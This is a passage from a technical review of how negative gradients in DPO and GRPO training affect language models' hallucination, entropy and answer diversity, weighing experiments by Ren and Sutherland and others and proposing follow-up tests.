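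### Borrowed answers come from upward pushes

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the material the model was given. Ren's thesis offers what it calls a hypothetical explanation for only one kind, in which a model takes something from its training data out of context. In the thesis's example, a user asks for Python code that calculates an F1 score with the library scikit-learn. The model imports a function called "fscore", which the library does not contain. The name may come from forum posts that use it informally.

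The evidence comes from the SFT runs. For each of the 500 probe prompts, Ren and Sutherland tracked the log-probability of a chosen response that belonged to a different training prompt. This log-probability rose throughout SFT, though more slowly than that of the correct response. The log-probability of chosen responses from the test set, which the model never trained on, rose slightly at first and then fell. The same pattern appeared in five models and on both preference datasets.

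They attribute the difference to an extra upward push. Training on the correct response affects both kinds of unrelated response through the kernel. But the model also trains on the response from the training set, paired with its own prompt, and part of the resulting push carries over to other prompts. In a second probe set, where neither the prompts nor the responses had appeared in training, the upward influence was weaker, as this account predicts.

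The curves don't show that the model ever gives a borrowed answer. If an answer's log-probability rises from −150 to −140, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, but its probability is still below 10⁻⁶⁰. Teacher forcing also makes the rise hard to interpret, because a model that has memorised a response can predict its twentieth token from the first nineteen, whatever the prompt was. The total log-probability can therefore rise a lot while the model remains just as unlikely to begin the response. Borrowing a phrase is more plausible than borrowing a whole answer, because the model can continue with memorised text after a few words that both answers share. Per-token log-probabilities would show where the rise occurred.

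Ren and Sutherland relate these curves to Gekhman and colleagues' *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), which they cite as an earlier observation that SFT introduces hallucinations. Gekhman and colleagues study facts that are new to the model, but Ren and Sutherland's probes don't separate new facts from familiar ones, and most Anthropic-HH conversations are not factual questions with a single correct answer. The curves suggest one way SFT might cause errors, but they don't show whether new facts are especially harmful.

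None of this involves squeezing. The same borrowed responses lost log-probability once DPO began. If their rise during SFT is a sign of more hallucination, this fall should count as a sign of less. But the correct responses fell too, so the gap in log-probability between the correct response and the borrowed one would be a better measure.

A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same factual questions, but leave a selected group of answers out of one copy's training data. Researchers would sample answers to the remaining questions and count how often each copy wrongly used a fact from the selected group. A higher count in the copy trained on those answers would show that SFT causes a model to borrow facts from other training answers when it generates text.

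### Can squeezing strengthen a wrong answer?

Negative gradients could also contribute to hallucination, because squeezing raises the probability of whatever is already most likely, true or not. Ren and Sutherland note that the argmax tokens need not form a preferred response, and that raising their probability reinforces the model's existing bias. In the earlier example where "floor" was the only correct word, pushing down "moon" raised the probability of "mat", the most likely word, from 0.60 to 0.70.

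Squeezing also strengthens right answers. A negative step on an unlikely token never changes which token is most likely at that position, so it can't turn a correct greedy answer into a wrong one there. It only makes sampling pick a different token less often.

Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.6 on every question. When that answer is wrong, the correct one has a probability of 0.25. If squeezing raises the top answer to 0.9 and shrinks the alternatives proportionally, the correct answer drops from 0.25 to about 0.06. Sampled answers still become more accurate overall as long as the top answer is right on more than about 38% of the questions. On questions where the top answer is wrong, the model gives it more consistently, so asking again is less likely to reveal the mistake.

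By this reasoning, squeezing should make a model more confident in its errors, but not necessarily make errors more common. Results on image captioning show no clear increase in errors. In Zhang, Cai and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ordinary DPO produced captions of about the same quality as SFT. They used SPICE, a score that compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in captions written by people. DPO scored 24.0 on the COCO dataset and 18.0 on Flickr30k, while SFT scored 24.3 and 17.5.

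Their method, which weakens the push on unlikely rejected captions, scored higher on both datasets (25.8 and 18.6), and they report that the model's confidence matched its accuracy better than with ordinary DPO. The method also changes the SFT stage, so these gains can't be attributed to the weaker push alone. SPICE is only an indirect measure of hallucination, because a caption can lose points for leaving something out as well as for making something up.

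Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, make the strongest claim about hallucination in models that handle images. They argue that when the chosen response loses probability, so do the words that describe the image, and that this probability moves to "language priors", word patterns that are common in text regardless of the image. A model might then mention a fork when the image shows only a plate, because the two words often occur together.

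They trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 preference pairs. Their method reduces the weight on the rejected response once the two responses are far enough apart. They report that this reversed the fall in the chosen response's implied reward. They also report that the method generally did better than others, including DPO, on a set of benchmarks that includes HallusionBench, which tests for hallucination about images.

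This links a weaker negative gradient to fewer hallucinations, but not necessarily through squeezing. Huang and colleagues instead emphasise that a rejected caption often names many of the same objects as the chosen one, so pushing it down also pushes down correct names. Squeezing would add to the harm only if the most likely token already came from language priors. If the most likely token matches the image, squeezing makes it more likely still.

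In the captioning tasks, the model generated some of the rejected responses by continuing a caption without seeing the image. Such text largely reflects language priors, so the negative gradient from these pairs directly counters the reliance on priors that is supposed to cause hallucination.

To test whether squeezing increases hallucination, researchers could record a model's most likely answers to factual questions, or questions about images, before training. They would then train one copy with DPO on unrelated preference pairs whose rejected responses are very unlikely, and another with SFT on the chosen responses alone. If squeezing affects the answers, sampling from the DPO copy should produce more errors than sampling from the SFT copy on questions where the original most likely answer was wrong, and fewer where it was right. If errors increase in both groups of questions, something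 else in DPO is the cause.

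## Does sampling from the model itself prevent squeezing?

Sampling from the model makes very unlikely tokens rarer in the training data, but it doesn't remove them. In the cat example, "floor", "sofa", "roof" and "moon" are valleys and together make up 40% of the model's samples. Pushing down any of them still moves probability onto "mat". Ren and Sutherland's evidence that on-policy data behave better comes from a logistic regression, so evidence about language models has to come from other researchers' experiments.

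### Fresh and stale samples in DPO

Fresh samples help preference training, as the comparison by Tajwar and colleagues suggested. In 2024, Guo and colleagues turned DPO into an online method. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes how it works: the current model samples two responses to a prompt, another language model picks the better one, and DPO trains on that pair.

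In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how recent the samples need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of responses to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. In separate runs, they trained it on ordinary user requests, pairing the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. A copy of the model generated the responses, and the researchers varied how many updates passed before the copy received the latest parameters. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and the win rate on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4.

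| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | | | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO did clearly worse than every other trained version, but it also trained on the model's own responses, sampled before training began. The experiment therefore compares responses sampled during training with responses sampled before it. It doesn't test training on text by other writers, which is the case Ren and Sutherland worry about most.

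Squeezing could explain part of the gap, because offline DPO keeps pushing down responses that earlier updates have already made unlikely. If squeezing is the cause, the damage must build up slowly, since samples up to 100 updates old worked as well on mathematics as samples from the latest model.

There are other explanations for a higher benchmark score, though, and we can't tell from the score which of them mattered. As the model improves, so do the chosen responses it samples, and offline DPO never gets these better examples. Fresh pairs also correct mistakes the current model makes, while old pairs may correct mistakes it no longer makes. In some runs, the reference model was updated together with the copy that generated the responses, which changes the loss.

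Researchers could separate the effects of squeezing and better examples by refreshing the chosen and rejected responses independently. If squeezing causes most of the gap, refreshing only the rejected responses should close most of it, and the most likely tokens should gain less probability than in the offline run. If better examples are the reason, refreshing only the chosen responses should help more.

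### Learning from wrong answers alone

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) allows a more direct test because an automatic check marks each sampled answer right or wrong, so researchers can train on only one kind. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. The model sampled eight answers to each problem. One run trained only on the right answers, raising their probability, and another trained only on the wrong answers, lowering theirs.

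They measured Pass@k for k up to 256. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and Pass@256 falls if the model narrows to a few approaches that don't work.

| Training signal | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
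| Wrong answers, plus right ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

Training on wrong answers alone raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points without reducing Pass@256. Entropy on held-out problems stayed close to the base model's throughout that run, but it dropped quickly in the run on right answers alone and more gradually under GRPO and PPO. If negative gradients caused strong squeezing on the model's own samples, the run on wrong answers alone should have lost the most entropy instead of the least.

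There are several reasons for caution:

- The base model's Pass@256 on MATH was also 96.9, so the training preserved the range of problems the model could solve and did not extend it. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the lead over GRPO there is a single problem.
- On Qwen3-4B, training on wrong answers had no clear advantage over GRPO. Pass@1 on MATH was 94.0 compared with 93.9, and Pass@64 was 98.0 compared with 98.2.
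- After hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, performance declined noticeably. Adding right answers at a tenth of the weight prevented this.
- The share of right answers in the training batches rose less than in the other runs. A model that has changed less will usually have lost less entropy, so the runs should also be compared at equal training accuracy.

*EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in entropy for Qwen3-8B trained to answer open-ended medical questions. Because these questions have no single right answer, a response counted as negative if its reward was below the average for its question. Entropy dropped rapidly when the model trained only on positive responses and stayed higher when it trained only on negative ones. In a run that used both, giving negative responses five times the weight of positive ones produced the highest reward but large fluctuations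 late in training.

They also report that negative responses increase diversity, based partly on the model's higher scores on Rouge-L and a reranker. Both scores measure similarity to a reference answer, so they are weak evidence of diversity, and the entropy curves are stronger.

### Two objectives with the same gradient

The difference between training on right and wrong answers is puzzling, because the two objectives that Zhu and colleagues write down are the same apart from a constant. Let $q(x)$ be the total probability that the model gives to right answers to problem $x$. The first objective maximises the probability of right answers, and the second minimises the probability of wrong ones:

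$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}} = -\mathbb{E}_x\,[\,q(x)\,], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,1 - q(x)\,] = 1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}$$

Every answer is either right or wrong, so lowering the total probability of wrong answers is the same as raising the total probability of right ones. The two objectives therefore have the same gradient for any model.

The same thing happens with single tokens in the five-word example. Suppose "floor" is the only right word. If we reward it whenever the model draws it, its logit rises by $0.25 \times 0.75h \approx 0.19h$ on average, and the logit of "mat" falls by $0.25 \times 0.60h = 0.15h$. The expected-step formula gave the same changes earlier for penalising the model's own errors.

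With unlimited samples and tiny steps, the two kinds of training would produce the same model, so the large differences in entropy and Pass@256 must come from how the experiment approximates the objectives. At least three aspects of that approximation could explain them.

**Finite samples.** Suppose a problem has two right answers and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The exact gradient is zero, since the model is always right. But if training rewards whichever answer the model happens to draw, one step with $h = 1$ raises that answer's probability to 0.73, making the model more likely to draw it again. On average the logits don't change, so nothing pulls the model back to an even split. Training on wrong answers alone makes no update here, because there are none. GRPO makes no update either, because it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves every answer with a weight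 of zero.

On a problem the model always gets wrong, training on right answers does nothing because it has none to learn from, while training on wrong answers keeps moving probability from one wrong answer to another. Training only on wrong answers should therefore preserve variety best in a model that already solves many of its training problems, a description that fits the two Qwen models Zhu and colleagues used.

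A result from machine translation also suggests that sampling noise can sharpen a model. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Choshen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a translation model's predictions more peaked even when every sampled translation received the same reward. The exact gradient is zero when the reward is constant, so the sharpening can't have come from a preference for better translations. With a constant positive reward, every update also pushes up the probability of the sampled translation, so the model sharpened on-policy without a negative gradient.

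**Normalisation.** The losses that Zhu and colleagues print divide each answer's contribution by its length $T$. This breaks the equality between the two objectives. Let $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ be the average directions in which the two kinds of training move the parameters. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{T}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Bigr] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{T}\Bigr]$$

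Training on right answers pushes the model more towards short answers than training on wrong answers does. Zeng and colleagues did see responses get shorter with positive samples and longer with negative ones, but they attribute this to rewards for the shortest route to a good answer.

Each batch contained answers to 1,024 problems, and the optimiser worked through it 256 problems at a time. If it made a single pass, it updated the model four times per batch, and the last three updates used samples from a slightly older version of the model. Clipping stopped a token from contributing to the update once its probability had moved by 20% in the intended direction.

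The GRPO and PPO runs also differed from the others because they included a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Researchers could test how much finite sampling matters by repeating the two runs with 8, 32 and 128 answers per problem, without dividing by length and with one small update per batch. If sampling noise causes the gap in entropy, the gap should shrink as the number of answers grows. If it stays the same, something else in the training setup is probably the cause.

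### Right answers that gain too little

Other experiments with on-policy data found that negative gradients can make the log-probability of right answers barely rise, or even fall, during training. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, which Ren and Sutherland co-wrote, calls this "lazy likelihood displacement".

The experiment used three models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each of these, it made one GRPO update to the original model on that question alone and measured the average change in the log-probability of the right answers. For some questions, the right answers hardly gained log-probability, and for a significant share of questions with DeepSeek-1.5B, they lost it. When the update left out the wrong answers, the right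 ones usually gained much more, and for many questions several times as much.

In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, the right answers to some questions gained less probability without the negative gradient. The paper suggests that squeezing may have helped here by moving probability towards right answers the model already favoured.

The questions with the smallest gains often had wrong answers that were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer listed the primes and described the method correctly, but then left out 29 and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of such an answer equally, including the correct steps that also appear in right answers. Shared words cause the same problem in DPO, and it can happen without squeezing.

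The paper's remedy reduces the penalty on selected tokens. For each token in a wrong answer, it estimates how much pushing that token down would lower the log-probability of the right answers. The estimate combines hidden-embedding similarity with the prediction-error coefficients from the cross-context formula. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the method weakens or removes the penalty on that token. The threshold depends on how strongly the right answers to the same question support one another.

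In the single-update test, this raised the gain for right answers on all the questions shown. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly, so the choice of tokens matters.

The effect on accuracy was smaller. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with selective penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.72 | 12.66 |
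| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The gain for the 3B model comes entirely from one small benchmark, AMC, where its score rose from 35.0 to 47.5. Its average over the other four benchmarks was about the same as under GRPO. Leaving out the negative gradient altogether lowered the average for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 39.84, so penalizing wrong answers helped the model overall, even though it held down the probability of some right ones.

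Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found a more severe version in models that learn to use a search engine. They trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters to answer questions over several turns, with search results inserted between passages of the model's own text. Under plain GRPO, all four of their main runs collapsed within 300 updates.

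In the run described in most detail, the log-probability of correct answers at first stayed flat while rewards rose. It declined slowly between updates 60 and 120, then dropped sharply, and the gradients grew until training failed. By updates 120 to 140, a single update lowered the log-probability of correct answers on more than half of the questions checked.

Deng and colleagues attribute the problem to wrong answers that have a low probability under the model and resemble right ones. Both conditions are common in search. A wrong answer often starts with a good search query, and by update 140 about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a right answer's search. Search results are also unlike the text the model would write, and the model gives its own continuation a lower probability with each round of searching. On-policy samples can therefore be quite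 unlikely when the model didn't write much of the context.

To test their explanation, they added a penalty that applies only when an update lowers the log-probability of a right answer or of an answer that GRPO gives a weight of zero. The penalty prevented the collapse in all four runs, which is good evidence that the falling log-probabilities contributed to it.

The collapse is weaker evidence for squeezing, because entropy rose sharply beforehand and the model eventually produced random tokens, whereas squeezing would have lowered entropy. A better explanation may be that training was pushing down likely tokens. As the model learns to search well, the tokens of a good query become very likely, and training pushes them down whenever a response begins with that query but ends in a wrong answer.

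### Peaks and valleys in the model's own samples

The softmax algebra explains why on-policy training can move entropy in either direction. YSS and colleagues derive the first-order change in entropy from one update on token $s$:

$$\Delta H \approx -d\,h\,\Bigl( p_s \log p_s - \sum_i p_i^2 \log p_i + H(p)\,\bigl(p_s - C(p)\bigr) \Bigr)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy before the update, and $d$ is 1 for an upward push and −1 for a downward one. The table shows the formula's results for the five-word example. The last column multiplies each change by the chance that the model draws the word.

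| Word pushed down | Chance of drawing it | Type | Change in entropy | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.60 | peak | +0.168h | +0.101h |
| floor | 0.25 | valley | −0.242h | −0.061h |
| sofa | 0.10 | valley | −0.285h | −0.028h |
| roof | 0.04 | valley | −0.247h | −0.010h |
| moon | 0.01 | valley | −0.196h | −0.002h |

The contributions add up to zero for every distribution. When we average over the model's own draws, the first two terms in the formula cancel, and the third is zero because the average probability of a drawn token is $C(p)$. Individual updates can therefore still squeeze under on-policy sampling, but enough of the downward pushes land on peaks to balance them.

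The balance is exact only if every draw receives the same push, but in practice the push depends on whether the answer is right. If "mat" is the only right word, training penalises the four valleys and entropy falls by about $0.101h$ on average. If "floor" is the only right word, entropy rises by about $0.061h$ on average. Rewarding the right word instead gives the same averages, as it must if the two objectives have the same gradient. Entropy tends to fall when the model's most likely token is right and to rise when it is wrong. A model that becomes more accurate will usually lose some entropy for this reason alone, so falling entropy under GRPO isn't evidence of harmful squeezing.

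YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B on the NuminaMath-LEAN mathematics problems. In each run, they kept only the updates from one of the four combinations of push and token type.

| Updates kept | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Upward pushes on peaks | Falls | Stable, but levels off early |
| Upward pushes on valleys | Rises | Collapses |
| Downward pushes on peaks | Rises | Collapses |
| Downward pushes on valleys | Falls | Improves at first, then collapses |

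Entropy moved in the predicted direction in all four runs, and again when they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B. The Qwen3-4B run with downward pushes on valleys did not collapse immediately, and they suggest this may be because the model started with lower entropy.

Rewarding a valley token can raise entropy. When the most likely token has most of the probability, raising a rarer token takes probability from it. In the five-word example, a small upward step on "floor" ($h = 0.1$) lowers the probability of "mat" from 0.600 to 0.575, and "sofa", "roof" and "moon" all gain slightly along with "floor".

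The rule for peaks has exceptions. With probabilities of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, the second token counts as a peak, but a small downward push on it lowers entropy. YSS and colleagues' proof that entropy cannot fall, to first order, covers only a downward push on the most likely token. They describe exceptions as rare in practice.

In token counts from three models, the models sampled low-probability tokens (valleys) much less often than high-probability ones (peaks). The valleys they did sample were mostly at high-entropy positions, where many continuations are plausible. On-policy squeezing should therefore happen mostly where the model is choosing between approaches.

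Preventing downward pushes on valleys is not a safe remedy by itself. YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B on a question-answering task with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tightened the clipping of downward updates, which, as in GRPO, mostly removes low-probability tokens from the update. Training still collapsed, without a fall in entropy. This fits the table above, because without the pushes on valleys, nothing balances the downward pushes on peaks.

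Combining the updates also showed that the balance is fragile. Training on peaks alone made the model collapse quickly, even though it included the stable upward pushes. Keeping all the downward pushes made the model learn quickly and then collapse, much as Zhu and colleagues found over long runs. Keeping all the upward pushes worked about as well as ordinary DAPO.

This last result led YSS and colleagues to propose Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), which keeps GRPO's sampling and clipping but trains only on answers whose reward is above the average for their problem. On HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from several documents, WAPO scored highest with all three models they tested. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 45.8, versus 41.3 for the next best method. On NuminaMath-LEAN, it trailed the best method by 1.2 to 3.2 points, so training on wrong answers may have helped there.

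Models trained with WAPO also kept giving varied answers. On HotpotQA, WAPO had the highest Pass@k of the methods compared for all three models, and on NuminaMath-LEAN with SmolLM3-3B, its Pass@16 matched the best baseline's. This seems to contradict the results of Zhu and colleagues, in which training on right answers alone lost the most variety.

The weights may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues give every right answer a weight of 1, however easy the problem. WAPO subtracts the average reward, so if the model solves a problem 90% of the time, each right answer has a weight of 0.1. If the model solves the problem every time, there is no update. WAPO therefore avoids most of the random drift between equally good answers. Its success supports the view that finite sampling caused much of the narrowing in the earlier experiment.

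Subtracting the average also means that the upward and downward halves of the update no longer have the same gradient. For a problem with success rate $q$, the right answers contribute $(1-q)\nabla q$ and the wrong ones $q\nabla q$. Training only on right answers therefore gives more weight to hard problems, and training only on wrong answers gives more weight to easy ones. As a result, comparing the two halves of GRPO mixes the effect of pushing up or down with the effect of problem difficulty.

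### One equation, two readings

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, draw the opposite conclusion from Zhu and colleagues about what negative updates do to diversity, although both start from the same equation. When training penalises a sampled token $s$, the logit of every other token $v$ changes by

$$\Delta z_v \propto p_s\,p_v$$

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the update raises each alternative's probability in proportion to its current value. They conclude that this preserves both the model's knowledge of which alternatives are plausible and the diversity of its answers. Wang and colleagues call the same proportionality "rich-get-richer". They argue that it strengthens the dominant token, leaves rare but valid continuations with almost no probability, and contributes to an irreversible loss of alternatives.

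The two readings apply to different kinds of token. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 6 when the right answer is 7. Their reading holds if 6 was the model's most likely answer, because penalising it then raises the probability of all the alternatives. Wang and colleagues' reading fits unlikely tokens, such as a bad one that the model occasionally samples, because penalising it can also lower the probability of valid alternatives.

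The equation also understates the problem for a single update. Its factor $p_s$ implies that penalising a token with probability 0.01 barely changes the other logits, but the training losses in both papers use the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. At the first update on a sample, the gradient of this ratio equals the gradient of the log-probability, so the penalty has its full strength however rare the token is. The factor $p_s$ reappears only in the average over many draws.

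Even exact on-policy training can still lower the probability of a valid alternative. Suppose "mat" and "sofa" are both right in the five-word example. The average step raises the logit of "mat" by $0.18h$ and that of "sofa" by $0.03h$. The probability-weighted average of all the logit changes is about $0.066h$, which is more than the increase for "sofa", so "sofa" loses probability. This happens even with unlimited samples, whether training rewards right words or penalises wrong ones. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that on-policy training can squeeze out valid alternatives, but negative updates are not a separate cause of this in the average step.

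To support their concern, they tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 MATH problems, using teacher forcing along reference solutions. The reference's next token was the model's first choice 83.84% of the time and among its top eight 97.47% of the time. They infer that collapsing onto the top token would eliminate about 16% of valid reasoning paths. But the 16% is the share of tokens where the model's first choice differs from the reference, and only some of those differences concern the reasoning. A solution can be worded differently and still be right. If every difference made a solution fail, and differences were independent, a 100-token solution would succeed only about twice in 100 million attempts.

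Their training runs are more informative. The table gives Pass@1 and Pass@K averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, where K is 16 or 256 depending on the benchmark.

| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 27.70 | 76.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 48.68 | 76.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, negative sample reinforcement | 48.58 | 77.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before training | 18.79 | 55.11 |
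| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | 25.08 | 43.82 |

On the Qwen model, their version of Zhu and colleagues' method kept slightly more variety than GRPO, at almost the same accuracy. This matches the direction of the original result, though the difference is less than one point. They describe this baseline as re-weighting negative samples, so it may also have included some right answers.

GRPO reduced Pass@K by more than 11 points on the Llama model, which shows that sampling from the model does not guarantee variety. But GRPO trains on both right and wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues ran the negative-sample baseline only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. So the loss on Llama could have come from squeezing, from random drift between right answers, or from the sharpening that normally occurs as a model becomes more accurate. Their method, which adds a pull towards the starting model's likely tokens when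 an answer is wrong, recovered about three of those points.

Training the Llama model once on only right answers and once on only wrong ones would help show whether squeezing causes the loss of variety, if both runs used the same weights for each problem and stopped at the same accuracy. Researchers could also record whether each penalised token was likely (a peak) or unlikely (a valley), and measure which tokens gained probability right after the penalty. If squeezing is the cause, most of the loss should follow penalties on valleys, and the probability should go to tokens that were already the most likely.

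## Can squeezing be reduced by changing the update?

Developers could avoid squeezing by training only on good responses, but negative updates often help. In a GRPO run described earlier, average accuracy fell when training left out the wrong answers. Several research groups therefore keep the negative update and change how it works.

### What negative updates contribute

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) measured the value of right and wrong answers separately. They trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights) for Mistral-7B, one on correct answers to school science questions from the ARC benchmark and the other on incorrect answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, they took each option's log-likelihood under the first adapter, subtracted its log-likelihood under the second, and picked the option with the highest result. Accuracy was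 60% for the original model, 66% with the first adapter alone and 81% with both. Training on 128 wrong answers instead of 64 raised accuracy by nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers raised it by less than one point on average.

Plausible wrong answers were the most useful negative examples. Wrong options from the same question helped more than answers to other science questions, which helped more than text from an unrelated benchmark. Even the unrelated text raised accuracy to 70%. Training on correct answers alone did little to lower the probability of plausible wrong answers.

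The second adapter learned wrong answers by ordinary SFT, and the subtraction happened only at test time, so neither adapter received a negative gradient. The experiment shows that wrong answers carry useful information, but not that pushing them down is a good way to use it. The second adapter may also have learned what wrong options in a benchmark look like. Still, a near miss usually has a higher probability than unrelated text, so a method that leaves out only very unlikely responses should keep most of the useful signal.

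Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, studied DPO itself. They recorded the fully trained model's answers to unseen prompts, then calculated whether each half of the update at earlier checkpoints made those answers more likely. Early in training, in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, the upward half made them more likely and the downward half made them less likely. Later the two halves swapped roles.

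They then removed each half at the stage when it pulled away from the final answers. One run left out the downward half for the first 3,000 steps with Pythia-2.8B and the first 120 with Qwen3-1.7B. Another started from a later DPO checkpoint and continued with only the downward half. Both did worse than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval, so each half was useful even at the stage when it was removed.

However, neither run removed the downward half of the update late in training, when rejected responses are least likely and squeezing should be strongest. The experiment supports keeping the downward half early on, but it doesn't show that it is still useful once a rejected response is very unlikely.

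The same paper proposes a schedule that gradually shifts the weight from the upward half to the downward half. Versions of this schedule led Qwen3-1.7B to beat its SFT starting point in 84–88% of comparisons and Llama3-8B in 70–78%, compared with 72% and 67% for ordinary DPO. These win rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers may explain some of the gain.

A DPO schedule that ends with mostly downward pushes doesn't do badly, though it should if squeezing were the main danger. One possible reason is that upward pushes on chosen responses also raise similar rejected ones, so the rejected responses are more probable when the downward pushes begin. This is a guess, because Wang, Wang and colleagues did not track which tokens gained probability.

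### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

Gradient-Gated DPO, by Mouiche and Bahi, and Cooling-Weighted DPO, the vision-language method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues, change the DPO loss in the same place. Both multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(r^+ - g\,r^-)\bigr)$$

As before, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities relative to the reference model. Both methods hold $g$ constant when they compute the gradient, so the downward push is $g$ times as strong as the upward one. They calculate the factor from the rejected response's current probability:

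$$g_{\text{gate}} = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\bigr), \qquad g_{\text{cool}} = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

In the gate, $s$ is either the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities or their 10th percentile. In the cooling weight, $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The constants $\tau$, $\alpha$ and $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ determine where the factor starts to fall and how steeply.

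For a 60-token rejected response with an initial log-probability of −130, the gate starts at 0.67 under the default settings for the geometric mean ($\alpha = 50$, $\tau = 0.10$). It falls to 0.18 when the log-probability reaches −160.

The gate never reaches zero because $s$ is never negative. The gate's minimum is 0.7% for the geometric mean and 44% for the percentile version, which uses $\tau = 0.005$. The cooling weight has no such minimum because log-probabilities can fall without limit.

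DPO weakens both pushes as the gap between the responses widens. Placing the factor inside the loss reduces the gap that the loss measures, so this weakening is slower. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response hasn't moved, and the rejected one has dropped by 30 as in the example. DPO's weight on the pair is then 0.047, while the gated loss gives the chosen response 0.37 and the rejected response $0.18 \times 0.37 \approx 0.066$. The gated method therefore pushes the rejected response down slightly harder than DPO would, but pushes the chosen response up about eight times as hard. Mouiche and Bahi recognise that this longer-lasting upward push contributes to their results.

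The table gives changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. Cal-DPO is an earlier variant of DPO that pulls the implicit reward of each response towards a fixed target.

| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
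| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, geometric mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Gating nearly eliminated the fall in unrelated responses, but it separated the pairs much less than DPO did. IPO is a fairer comparison because it separated the pairs as much as the geometric-mean gate did. Its unrelated responses still fell more than five times as far. Cal-DPO came close to the gated results without checking whether a response was unlikely, so limiting how far each response moves may provide most of the benefit.

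Argmax probability also rose less for the gated models in the plotted curves, which is direct evidence of less squeezing, though Mouiche and Bahi give a number only for plain DPO. The chosen response gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Two AI judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52–69% of cases, but the comparisons used just 30 prompts, so the evidence for better answers is weak.

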